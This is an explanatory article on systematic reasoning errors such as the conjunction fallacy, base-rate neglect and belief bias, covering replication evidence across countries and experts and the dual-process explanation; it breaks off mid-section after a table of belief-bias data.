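# Why people make systematic reasoning errors, and whether the errors are adaptive

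## What counts as a reasoning error

A systematic reasoning error is a mistake of judgement or inference that many people make, in the same direction, when they face the same kind of problem. Examples include a doctor overestimating what a positive test shows and a gambler expecting black after a long run of red. Cognitive psychologists have collected such errors since the 1960s, and philosophers and economists have argued over how to interpret them. Few doubt that the errors occur. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) judged most of the experimental results robust and easy to replicate. Researchers disagree about why people make these errors and whether the errors are adaptive, meaning that they come from ways of thinking that serve people well on the whole.

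### Ignorance, random error and bias

A bias, or systematic error, is a departure from the right answer in a consistent direction. Many wrong answers have other causes. Someone who never learned a method for extracting square roots will fail to find the root of 19,163 out of ignorance. Someone who knows the method may still drop a digit, which is a random error because the slip is as likely to make the answer too high as too low. If a thousand people make such slips, the average of their answers will be close to the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, because the errors don't cancel out.

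*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates bias with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks, which is sensible, since more distant things in any one scene look more blurred. But they overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. Judging distance by sharpness is a heuristic, a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information (here, the weather). The heuristic usually helps, but it produces these systematic errors, or biases, as a by-product.

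Ignorance is harder to separate from bias than random error is, because a person can know a rule and still not use it. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, distinguished errors of comprehension, where people do not recognise that the rule they have broken is valid, from errors of application, where they accept the rule but do not apply it. One of the two men used to ask squash players whether the better player is more likely to win a game to 9 points or a game to 15. Most said it made no difference, although all of them knew some statistics. He then pointed out that a fluke is less likely in a large sample than in a small one, and nearly all agreed at once that the better player should want the longer game. They already knew the rule but had not thought of a squash match as a sample.

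Samuels and his co-authors define people's reasoning competence as the set of internal rules they reason with when fatigue, alcohol or inattention doesn't interfere. They describe a more pessimistic interpretation of the experiments, in which this set lacks the correct rules for many problems and people use cruder ones instead.

### The need for a norm

We judge an answer wrong by comparing it with a norm, or standard. The norm may be a rule of logic, the probability calculus, or success in the world. Logic and probability mostly test coherence, which is whether a person's judgements agree with one another. Testing correspondence, which is whether judgements agree with the facts, requires checking those facts. For example, if people state a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, an experimenter can look the quantity up. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed,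 the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time.

A person's probability judgements can be consistent with one another and still be unreasonable. Tversky and Kahneman imagined someone who thinks tails becomes more likely with each consecutive head. His probabilities for coin tosses might all be consistent, but he probably also believes that earlier tosses don't affect later ones, which contradicts them. They concluded that good judgements must be compatible with everything else a person believes, and admitted that no simple formal procedure can check this.

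The person may also have understood the question differently from the experimenter, in which case the answer may break no rule. Kahneman and Tversky warned against both treating reasonable answers as errors and finding an excuse for every answer. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, goes further and disputes whether logic and probability are the right norms for much of life, but the standard solutions to the puzzles below assume these norms.

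### Five puzzles

Researchers look for bias mostly with conflict problems, test questions built so that the tempting answer differs from the one the norm requires.

The most argued-over of them concerns a woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second option drew 85% of the students. It cannot be the more probable one. Write T for "bank teller" and F for "active feminist". Every bank teller either is an active feminist or is not, so

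P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(T) is at least as large as P(T and F). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds for any two events, whatever Linda is like. Psychologists call a violation of this rule the conjunction fallacy. A fallacy is a type of inference or argument that seems good but violates a norm.

People make this error because they judge how probable something is by how well it matches a type, a heuristic Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. The description of Linda matches a feminist bank teller better than it matches a bank teller. In a longer version with eight statements about her, the average ranking by probability and the average ranking by resemblance correlated at .98. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman had a new group rate the probability of each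 statement on a nine-point scale, which gives people less reason to read the words that way. In that group, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Training reduced the error a good deal but didn't remove it. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the figure on the same kind of scale was 36%.

The second puzzle needs only school algebra. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? "Ten cents" springs to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars,

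x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this problem to separate intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberation, which is slow and effortful (he and many others also call them System 1 and System 2). His evidence shows why the usual mistake is a bias. Random slips would produce scattered answers, but nearly everyone who gets the problem wrong says ten cents. Frederick often found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents in the margins of the test papers, and never the other way round. Ignorance of algebra doesn't explain the mistake, because people do far better on a problem that has the same structure but no answer that comes readily to mind. In that problem, a banana and a bagel cost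 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, published the four-card selection task in 1966. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The correct choice is A and 7, because only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number can falsify the rule.

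| Card | Hidden side that would break the rule | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number | Yes |
| T | None, since the rule covers only vowels | No |
| 4 | None, since a consonant may also go with an even number | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

So the answer is A and 7. Turning over the 4 tests nothing, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule, but it is tempting because a vowel would agree with the rule. More than 90% of Wason's subjects got the answer wrong, according to Big Think. One of them told Wason that he was very unhappy about his choice but would make it again.

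Logic and belief can conflict in a syllogism. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. For example, all whales are mammals, and some mammals live in the sea; therefore, some whales live in the sea. Each statement is true, but the argument is invalid. Replacing "whales" with "cats" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false, because the mammals that live in the sea need not include any members of the group in the first premise.

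Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people valid and invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. According to Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), people accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. They accepted 46% of the unbelievable conclusions that followed and 8% of those that did not. Validity therefore raised acceptance by 38 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and made no difference when it was believable. This effect of believability is called belief bias, and it is stronger for invalid arguments (92% against 8%) than for valid ones (92% against 46%).

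The last puzzle is a screening test. Suppose that 1% of the women who come for screening have a certain cancer. The test detects 80% of the women who have it, and it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the women who do not. A woman tests positive. How probable is it that she has cancer? A figure near 80% suggests itself, but 80% is the probability of a positive result given cancer, and the question asks for the probability of cancer given a positive result. Bayes' rule converts the one into the other. With the vertical bar standing for "given",

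P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ P(positive).

Positive results come from two groups of women, so the divisor is a sum. Women with cancer contribute 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, and women without it contribute 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.09504. Hence

P(cancer | positive) = 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.09504) ≈ 0.078,

or about 7.8%. Healthy women so outnumber the sick that false alarms exceed true detections by roughly twelve to one. To neglect the 1% is to neglect the base rate, the frequency of the condition before anyone has seen a test result.

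Doctors neglect base rates too. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave physicians a mammography problem in terms of probabilities, only 8% came close to the answer given by Bayes' rule, though more did when the same information was presented as counts of women. Samuels and colleagues describe an older example, in which staff and students at Harvard Medical School were asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease. The disease had a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and the test had a false-positive rate of 5%, so the answer is about 2%. However, 45% of them answered 95%, which is the result of subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% and ignoring the prevalence.

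### How the picture changed

Such results surprised psychologists, who had expected people to reason better. According to Kahneman and Tversky, researchers in the two decades after the Second World War borrowed their descriptions of behaviour from theories of ideal choice and portrayed people as nearly optimal decision-makers. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles in "Man as intuitive statistician" and found the laws of statistics "a good first approximation" to a psychological theory of inference. Gigerenzer, a declared party to the dispute, recounts this review and adds that Ward Edwards similarly concluded a year later that people are fairly good Bayesians who revise their beliefs too little. These studies used real chance devices, while the later ones mostly used word problems.

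Wason's early work on logic had suggested the opposite. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, telling them each time whether the set obeyed the rule. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and proposed sets that fitted their guess. These sets also obeyed the real rule, so the answers could not show students that their guess was too narrow. Only six students announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one. They tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. Even after hearing that a rule was wrong, students proposed another set that fitted it in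 more than half the cases.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman extended the criticism to people's intuitive use of statistics. Their 1974 article reviewed several years of experiments, including one that resembles the screening test. Subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half believed that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and half believed the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the first group. The two groups gave practically the same answers. For a sketch written to give no relevant information, both groups said 50%, although with no sketch at all they correctly said 70% and 30%. Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics behind such answers "quite useful" but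 held that they sometimes produce severe and systematic errors.

The 1983 Linda problem ruled out an objection still open to defenders of the older picture, that subjects might not have believed the stated proportions or thought them relevant. The conjunction rule needs no base rates and holds for every assignment of probabilities, so whatever people believe about Linda, they are wrong to rank the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained students to obey the rule when the two statements appeared side by side, and they described their later versions of the problem as increasingly desperate attempts to make people see it.

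### Five explanations

Researchers have since offered five main explanations of such errors, some of which can be true together. On the two-process view, intuition gives a quick answer and people often fail to check it by deliberation. The ecological view is that people use simple heuristics that work in familiar surroundings but fail on problems designed to defeat them. Theories of resource rationality hold that people have limited time, memory and computation, and that some errors result from using these well. According to error management theory, evolution favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if the total number of mistakes goes up. The upbringing view attributes both good and bad reasoning to the rules and habits that people learn, or fail to learn, from schooling and culture.

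## How widely the errors persist

The five explanations differ on what causes the errors, but all of them depend on the errors being real and common. Psychologists have had good reason to check this, because since about 2010 other teams have failed to reproduce many well-known findings in the field, and much of the early research on judgement used small groups of students from a single university.

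### Which findings hold up

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The team ran each experiment on about half of its 125 samples of participants. It registered its plans before collecting data and asked the original researchers for advice. Fifteen of the 28 experiments gave a statistically significant result in the original direction.

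The median effect also shrank, from a Cohen's d of 0.60 in the original experiments to 0.15 in the repeats. Cohen's d, often used in psychology to express the size of an effect, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. Psychologists usually count 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

The 28 experiments covered moral dilemmas and political values as well as reasoning, and the organisers did not pick them at random, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how often experiments on reasoning errors succeed. The table lists the main experiments on judgement and reasoning. A minus sign means that the effect was in the opposite direction.

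| Effect | What the original study reported | Original d | Repeat d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | People infer a writer's opinion from an essay even when someone else assigned the position | 2.47 (US), 0.74 (Japan) | 1.82 |
| False consensus, supermarket story | People think their own choice is more common than those who choose otherwise think it is | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| False consensus, traffic-ticket story | The same | 0.80 | 0.95 |
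| Less is better | A $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Framing of a saving | People will travel to save $5 on a cheap item but not on a dear one | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Tempting fate | Students think a teacher is likelier to call on them if they have not done the reading | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Incidental anchor | People predict higher sales for a phone called P97 than for one called P17 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
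| Order of comparison | Two countries seem more alike when the less prominent one comes first | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Hard-to-read type | People solve more syllogisms when the type is hard to read | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| Feeling and risk | A film star's kiss beats $50 when the chance of either is 1%, but not when both are certain | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| Choosing and rejecting | The same parent wins and loses custody more often, depending on the question | 0.35 | −0.13 |

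The effects in the first four rows are large, and each was statistically significant in at least 89% of the samples. In the less-is-better experiment, the scarf came from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and the coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Each person saw only one gift and rated the giver's generosity from 0 to 6. The average rating was 5.50 for the scarf's giver and 4.61 for the coat's, apparently because people compared each gift with others of its type.

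False consensus is harder to classify as an error. In the supermarket story, people who chose the first option thought on average that 69% of others would do the same, while people who chose the second thought that 43% would choose the first. At least one average must be wrong. But a person who knows little about others may reasonably treat their own choice as some evidence of what others would do, so the gap alone does not show that any one person reasoned badly.

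The best-studied framing effect was tested in the first Many Labs project but not in Many Labs 2. It concerns a disease that threatens 600 lives. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, yet people tend to choose the certain outcome in the first and the gamble in the second. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the effect at about d = 0.60, roughly equivalent to 65% of the first group and 35% of the second choosing the certain outcome. The review also cites a survey by Im and Chen, who found an effect of similar size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. The effect persisted during a real epidemic. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*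 reports a d of 0.69, slightly more than in the first Many Labs project.

Some effects depend on wording. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a reader might wonder what happens to them. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports that the size and even the direction of such effects depend on whether each option mentions both its good and its bad outcomes, but that complete descriptions do not eliminate the effect.

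Anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, also depends on how the experimenter presents the number. In one older experiment, people received a figure that was far too low or far too high, such as 100 or 50,000 babies born each day in the United States, before giving their estimate. Their estimates leaned towards the figure, and *Ok Google* reports that the first Many Labs project obtained the same result. The phone experiment in Many Labs 2 only put a number in a product's name, and its 6,826 participants showed almost no effect. So the evidence for anchoring is good when people consider the number as a possible answer, but poor when the number only appears nearby.

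The custody experiment may belong with these cases. It described one parent with average traits and another with strong good and bad points. In the original, most people picked the second parent both when awarding custody and when denying it. Many Labs 2 found a slight tendency the other way. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one mixed result. In the mixed one, the original researcher, Eldar Shafir, and a colleague updated the attributes in the descriptions and obtained the effect again. An effect may persist even when its old test questions have become outdated, but rewriting the questions after a failure also gives its defenders more chances to find it.

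Other findings failed to replicate. The experiment on hard-to-read type had 41 participants and seemed to show that a little difficulty makes people stop and think. When 2,580 people took the test in English in laboratories, those given the harder type solved an average of 1.10 syllogisms, compared with 1.13 for those given the easier type. Several studies of priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to steer behaviour, also failed to replicate.

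A better-known study that failed to replicate is an early test of availability, the heuristic of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as R appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first, although the letters in the test are more common in third place. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people find it easier to think of words by their first letter. Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of the original research, repeated the study with two colleagues in 1998 and found no such systematic bias. He describes this as the only attempted replication up to 2024. One failed replication does not refute availability in general, but textbooks had treated the result of a single experiment as settled for decades.

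### Countries and incomes

The errors that do appear are found in many places. In Many Labs 2, the size of a result depended greatly on the effect being studied and hardly at all on the sample. The order of the tasks made little difference, and neither did testing people online rather than in a laboratory. Klein and colleagues also compared samples from more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. Of the 14 effects that clearly replicated, 13 were of similar size in both groups. The original study of correspondence bias, for example, had found it much weaker in Japan than in the United States, but the effect sizes in Many Labs 2 were 1.81 for the WEIRD samples and 1.84 for the others.

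Kai Ruggeri, a behavioural scientist at Columbia University, has led several studies across countries. One concerned prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, feel losses more keenly than gains, and give extra weight to certainty. The last of these leads people to break the standard rule of expected utility, which values an option by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability. Most people in 1979 preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. If u stands for the worth of a sum, and nothing is worth zero, this choice means that

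u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000).

So anyone who takes the certain 3,000 should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. But most people took the 20% chance of 4,000.

Ruggeri's team put Kahneman and Tversky's original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The pattern of answers matched the original on 94% of the items. Of the 13 contrasts Kahneman and Tversky drew between pairs of choices, 12 came out as prospect theory predicts, and in some countries all 13 did. Many of the effects were weaker than in 1979, according to Ars Technica's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), probably because small early samples tend to give exaggerated results.

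Ruggeri's team later tested whether biases help to keep people poor. Nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries answered 15 questions on ten biases in financial decisions. The team compared adults on low incomes with people who had grown up poor and become better off. If avoiding biases helps people out of poverty, the second group should have shown fewer of them. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten, and the chance of showing a bias did not differ significantly between countries. The participants reported their own incomes and were not a representative sample, and the study could have missed small differences. The results still count against the idea that these errors mainly affect the poor.

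Local conditions affect some choices. People everywhere tend to prefer a smaller sum now to a larger sum later, but the preference is much stronger in countries with extreme inflation. There the later sum may buy less by the time it arrives, so impatience is often sensible. A test that scores every impatient answer as a bias will count a difference in circumstances as a difference in reasoning.

### Experts and large rewards

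Physicians, who make such judgements for a living, also often do badly on screening problems stated in probabilities. In a study published in 2014, Arjun Manrai and colleagues put the question from the 1978 Harvard Medical School study to 61 people at a Boston hospital, most of them doctors. Fourteen answered correctly, and the most common answer was still 95%.

In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported testing 167 US federal magistrate judges for five biases. All five affected the judges' decisions, though the judges did somewhat better than other groups on framing and on problems that tempt people to judge by resemblance. In one problem, the judges set damages for a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a baseless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the court's minimum. Those judges awarded 29% less on average than the rest.

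Professional philosophers are a severe test of whether the errors persist, since they train in argument and many know the puzzles. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers a version of the disease problem and a set of moral dilemmas. The wording of the options and the order of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers as much as they swayed other academics. Making the philosophers wait before answering and urging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among those who said they were experts on the issues in question.

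*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people err because nothing depends on their answers. The study raised the payment for good answers to a hundred times the usual level, or more than a month's income. Its 1,236 participants were college students in Nairobi, where a research budget can pay for incentives of that size. Some students earned nothing for accuracy, some could earn a standard laboratory payment, and some could earn the very large one. The tasks covered base-rate neglect, anchoring, quick intuitive answers to questions like the bat-and-ball problem, and failures of contingent thinking (working out what would follow if something were the case).

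The students with the most to gain put in more effort, and their response times rose by 40%, but their accuracy improved very little or not at all. Enke and colleagues report that the largest gains came from relying less on intuition, but that the money did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks. Any theory that attributes the errors to a lack of effort must therefore explain why so much extra effort improved accuracy so little. The experiment does not show how people handle large decisions outside the laboratory, where they can often get advice, take more time or learn from an earlier mistake.

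### The average, the majority and the individual

"People neglect base rates" can mean that answers are wrong on average, that nearly everyone gets them wrong, or that certain people repeatedly make the error across different tasks. Most of the evidence concerns averages, and it is strong for the effects that replicate.

An average effect can exist even if most people don't make the error. In Many Labs 2, 49% of one group would make a 20-minute trip to save money on a cheap item, and 32% of another group would make it to save the same amount on an expensive one. The total bill was the same in both cases. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so both figures estimate what the same population would do. The share of people who make the error, meaning they would travel only for the cheap item, must therefore be at least 49 − 32 = 17%. It cannot exceed 49%, because the other 51%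 would not travel even for the cheap item.

Nearly everyone gets Wason's four-card task and the original Linda problem wrong, although the error rate in later replications of the Linda problem varies with the format. Few puzzles have error rates this high. In Ruggeri's study of income, between 28% and 70% of participants showed each bias, and the average participant showed about three. Most people probably make some of these errors, but that doesn't mean most people make any particular one.

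It is harder to establish whether the same people err on every task. Suppose half the population fails each of two tasks. If one half is error-prone and the other is not, 50% of people will fail both tasks, but if failing one has nothing to do with failing the other, only 25% will. Many classic experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because each participant sees one version of a problem and the bias shows up only when groups are compared.

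Ruggeri's team gave 3,346 people questions on different biases and found that showing one bias was a poor predictor of showing another, except for two related measures of overconfidence. But the team asked only 15 questions about ten biases, so they had just one or two answers for judging each tendency. Someone who answers such a question at random will sometimes appear biased, and this noise pushes correlations towards zero. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff used longer tests in a 2007 study of adult decision-making and found that people who did well on one of seven tasks tended to do well on the others. So there is some general skill at avoiding errors, although a single question measures it poorly.

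Mental capacity doesn't protect people equally from every error. Working memory is the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a preregistered replication, found no association between this capacity and the framing effect, even though more of it might be expected to help people notice that two descriptions mean the same thing. We would not expect this result if people simply ranged from poor to good reasoners on a single scale.

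### The people missing from the samples

The participants in these studies come from many countries but have much in common. In Many Labs 2, their average age was about 23, they did the tasks on a computer or tablet, and 39% of them were in the United States. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that such samples could not have revealed much cultural variation. The participants came from universities and an online job market, and students in distant countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their less educated neighbours. The division into WEIRD and other countries was also crude. For example, it grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but put Uruguay in the other group.

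The critics, including the three psychologists who introduced the term WEIRD, reanalysed the data using a finer measure of cultural distance from the United States. Their results did not substantially change the conclusions of Many Labs 2. However, 91% of the samples scored below 0.15 on this measure, while distances worldwide reach about 0.3. The critics also simulated projects of the same design and found that these had little power to detect cultural differences that did exist.

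The agreement between countries is therefore good evidence about educated people who are used to screens and questionnaires, but much weaker evidence about humanity in general. More than 700 million adults have never been to school, and whether they make the same errors is especially relevant to the upbringing view.

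## The two-process view: quick answers left unchecked

On the two-process view, people make a systematic error only when intuition gives them a wrong answer and deliberation then fails to correct it. The view's best-known defenders are Daniel Kahneman and two psychologists of reasoning, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) used the two-process view to revise his account of why people misjudge distance on hazy days. He and Tversky had treated the error as a by-product of judging distance by how sharp objects look. But people know when the day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly don't. Kahneman therefore attributed the error to both a mistaken impression of distance and a failure to correct it.

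### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Shane Frederick traced many wrong intuitions to what they call attribute substitution. A person sets out to judge one attribute of something, such as its probability, but instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone who wants to know what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may judge by how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind, which is the availability heuristic. In the Linda problem, people judge resemblance instead of probability.

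According to Kahneman, some attributes, such as size, distance, similarity, and pleasantness, make good substitutes because people assess them all the time without meaning to. Other substitutes depend on what a person has just been thinking about. In a 1988 survey that he cites, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students who had just thought about dating used it to judge how happy they were.

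Kahneman and Tversky tested for substitution in 1973 with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who is intelligent but not creative, likes order and has little feeling for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and size had a correlation of −.65. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew the sketch came from dubious tests taken in high school, which was a good reason to ignore it and go by the size of each field. But their ranking correlated .97 with the ranking by resemblance.

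The average ranks differed widely from field to field. Kahneman pointed out that this happens only when most people rank the fields in much the same way, so the averages were not hiding widespread disagreement. The students may have taken "likely" to mean "similar", though Kahneman thought this implausible in educated people. He added that people who notice the difference revise or abandon their first answer. In his view, people understand the question but fail to notice that they have answered a different one.

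Attribute substitution doesn't account for every bias. Kahneman himself excluded anchoring, in which a number makes one possible answer come to mind more easily but doesn't replace the original question with another.

### From first impulse to final answer

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Solving it takes an equation or some trial and error. But $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is a plausible price for a ball, so "10 cents" comes to mind at once. Almost everyone reports this first impulse. It would be the right answer to an easier problem, in which the bat costs $1.

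The intuitive answer also feels right. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, draw on Valerie Thompson's work on this feeling of rightness. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less time they spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. A strong feeling of rightness can therefore stop people from rethinking a wrong answer.

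The last step is deliberation. A single addition shows that 10 cents is wrong. Yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer, and Kahneman concluded that they had not checked. Anyone who does check must still hold back the first answer and work out a better one. Students did this on Frederick's test papers, where they crossed out their first answers.

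Evans coined the term "default-interventionist" for theories in which intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation sometimes intervenes. In a rival theory by Steven Sloman, both start at the same time and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that intuition is usually much quicker, so its answer would have to wait for deliberation. They add that deliberation needs working memory, which is too limited to use on every problem. They expect people to intervene only when they care about the answer and the problem is hard and unfamiliar.

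Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they avoid thinking harder than they need to, but unwillingness to think can't fully explain their errors. In the Nairobi experiment, very large rewards made students think for longer but hardly improved their accuracy. This may be because, on Kahneman's account, people are unaware of the substitution, so they have little reason to doubt the answer and may spend the extra time on the wrong question.

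To correct the answer, people also need to think of the right rule. Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and their colleagues gave people problems with the same statistical structure in several settings. People reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and rarely about an individual's psychology. A person who never learned the rule lacks what Stanovich calls mindware, and cannot apply it however hard they think.

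The framing effect may persist for a similar reason. People who see both versions of the disease problem almost always agree that both call for the same choice. But in the usual experiment each person sees only one version, so nothing prompts a comparison. This might be why a larger working memory did not protect people from the effect.

This explanation is so flexible that it risks fitting any result. If people get a problem wrong, the rule did not come to mind, and if they get it right, it did. Kahneman denied that the argument was circular, because psychologists know from other research what brings a statistical rule to mind, such as an explicit mention of sampling or an instruction to think like a statistician. That defence is fair when a researcher names the cue before running the experiment, but much weaker when the explanation comes afterwards, as it does for the Nairobi students.

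### What makes thinking intuitive or deliberate

The labels "fast" and "slow" are convenient, but they define the two kinds of thinking poorly. Theorists have described the two kinds in many other ways, such as unconscious and conscious, or associative and rule-based. Güss and Powell (2026) compared these pairs of terms in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, partly by using a language model to measure how similar their definitions were, and concluded that they describe much the same thing.

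Evans and Stanovich once grouped the terms together themselves but came to regret it, because readers assumed that all the listed features must occur together. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer attacked the two-process view on this basis. Six pairs of opposites can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two would ever occur if the features on each side always came together.

Evans and Stanovich reply that nobody needs to claim this, since only a few features define the two kinds. Intuition is autonomous, meaning it starts whenever something triggers it and uses hardly any controlled attention or working memory. Deliberation requires working memory, and people use it for mental simulation, or thinking through a situation they suppose but do not believe. They must keep the supposition separate from their picture of the real world, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling.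 For example, someone can check the bat-and-ball answer by supposing that the ball costs 10 cents and working out the total.

On this definition, speed and effort usually differ between the two kinds of thinking but do not define them. People can deliberate quickly and carelessly, so a fast answer is not necessarily intuitive. Evans and Stanovich also gave up the terms System 1 and System 2, because intuition is not a single system. It includes emotional reactions, learned associations, and skills that people have practised until they no longer need attention.

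Practised skills are one reason proponents of the two-process view deny that intuition is always wrong. A chess master immediately sees possibilities that a beginner has to search for. Research by Gary Klein, which Kahneman cites, found that experienced fire captains rarely compare options, because usually only one comes to mind.

How well intuition works depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have had practice with, and if nobody exploits those who rely on them. In a hostile environment, such cues are missing, or other people arrange them for their own profit, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Researchers design conflict problems to be hostile, so the error rate on them is a poor guide to how often intuition fails in ordinary life.

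Deliberation can also lead to errors, since people sometimes reason carefully from a false rule or use reasoning to defend an answer they already have. In Wason's task, people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, apparently by intuition, and then justify the choice by the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no one who has explained a wrong answer by citing the bias that produced it, although most people who answer correctly can explain how they reached their answer.

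### Ability, time pressure and memory load

If the right answer requires deliberation, people with a greater capacity for it should do better, and people who are short of time or have to remember something else at the same time should do worse. Early evidence supported both predictions.

From the late 1990s, Stanovich and Richard West found that people with higher cognitive ability more often gave the normative answer to many of the classic problems, rather than the popular wrong one. The exceptions also fit the two-process view. In some versions of the four-card task, a realistic story helps people choose the right cards, and the correlation with ability largely disappears because intuition is enough.

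People must also be inclined to use the ability they have. Evans and colleagues found in 2010 that people of higher ability suppressed belief bias only when instructed to reason logically. Stanovich therefore treats thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to seek other points of view before reaching a conclusion, as separate from ability.

These correlations do not show whether more able people succeed by correcting a bad intuition or by having a better one to begin with. Stanovich also uses the correlations to argue that the standard norms are correct, but that argument needs further premises.

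Experiments that restrict deliberation are better evidence about causes. Syllogisms are useful here because researchers can measure the influence of logic separately from that of belief. Across the three belief-bias experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, people accepted these shares of the conclusions:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

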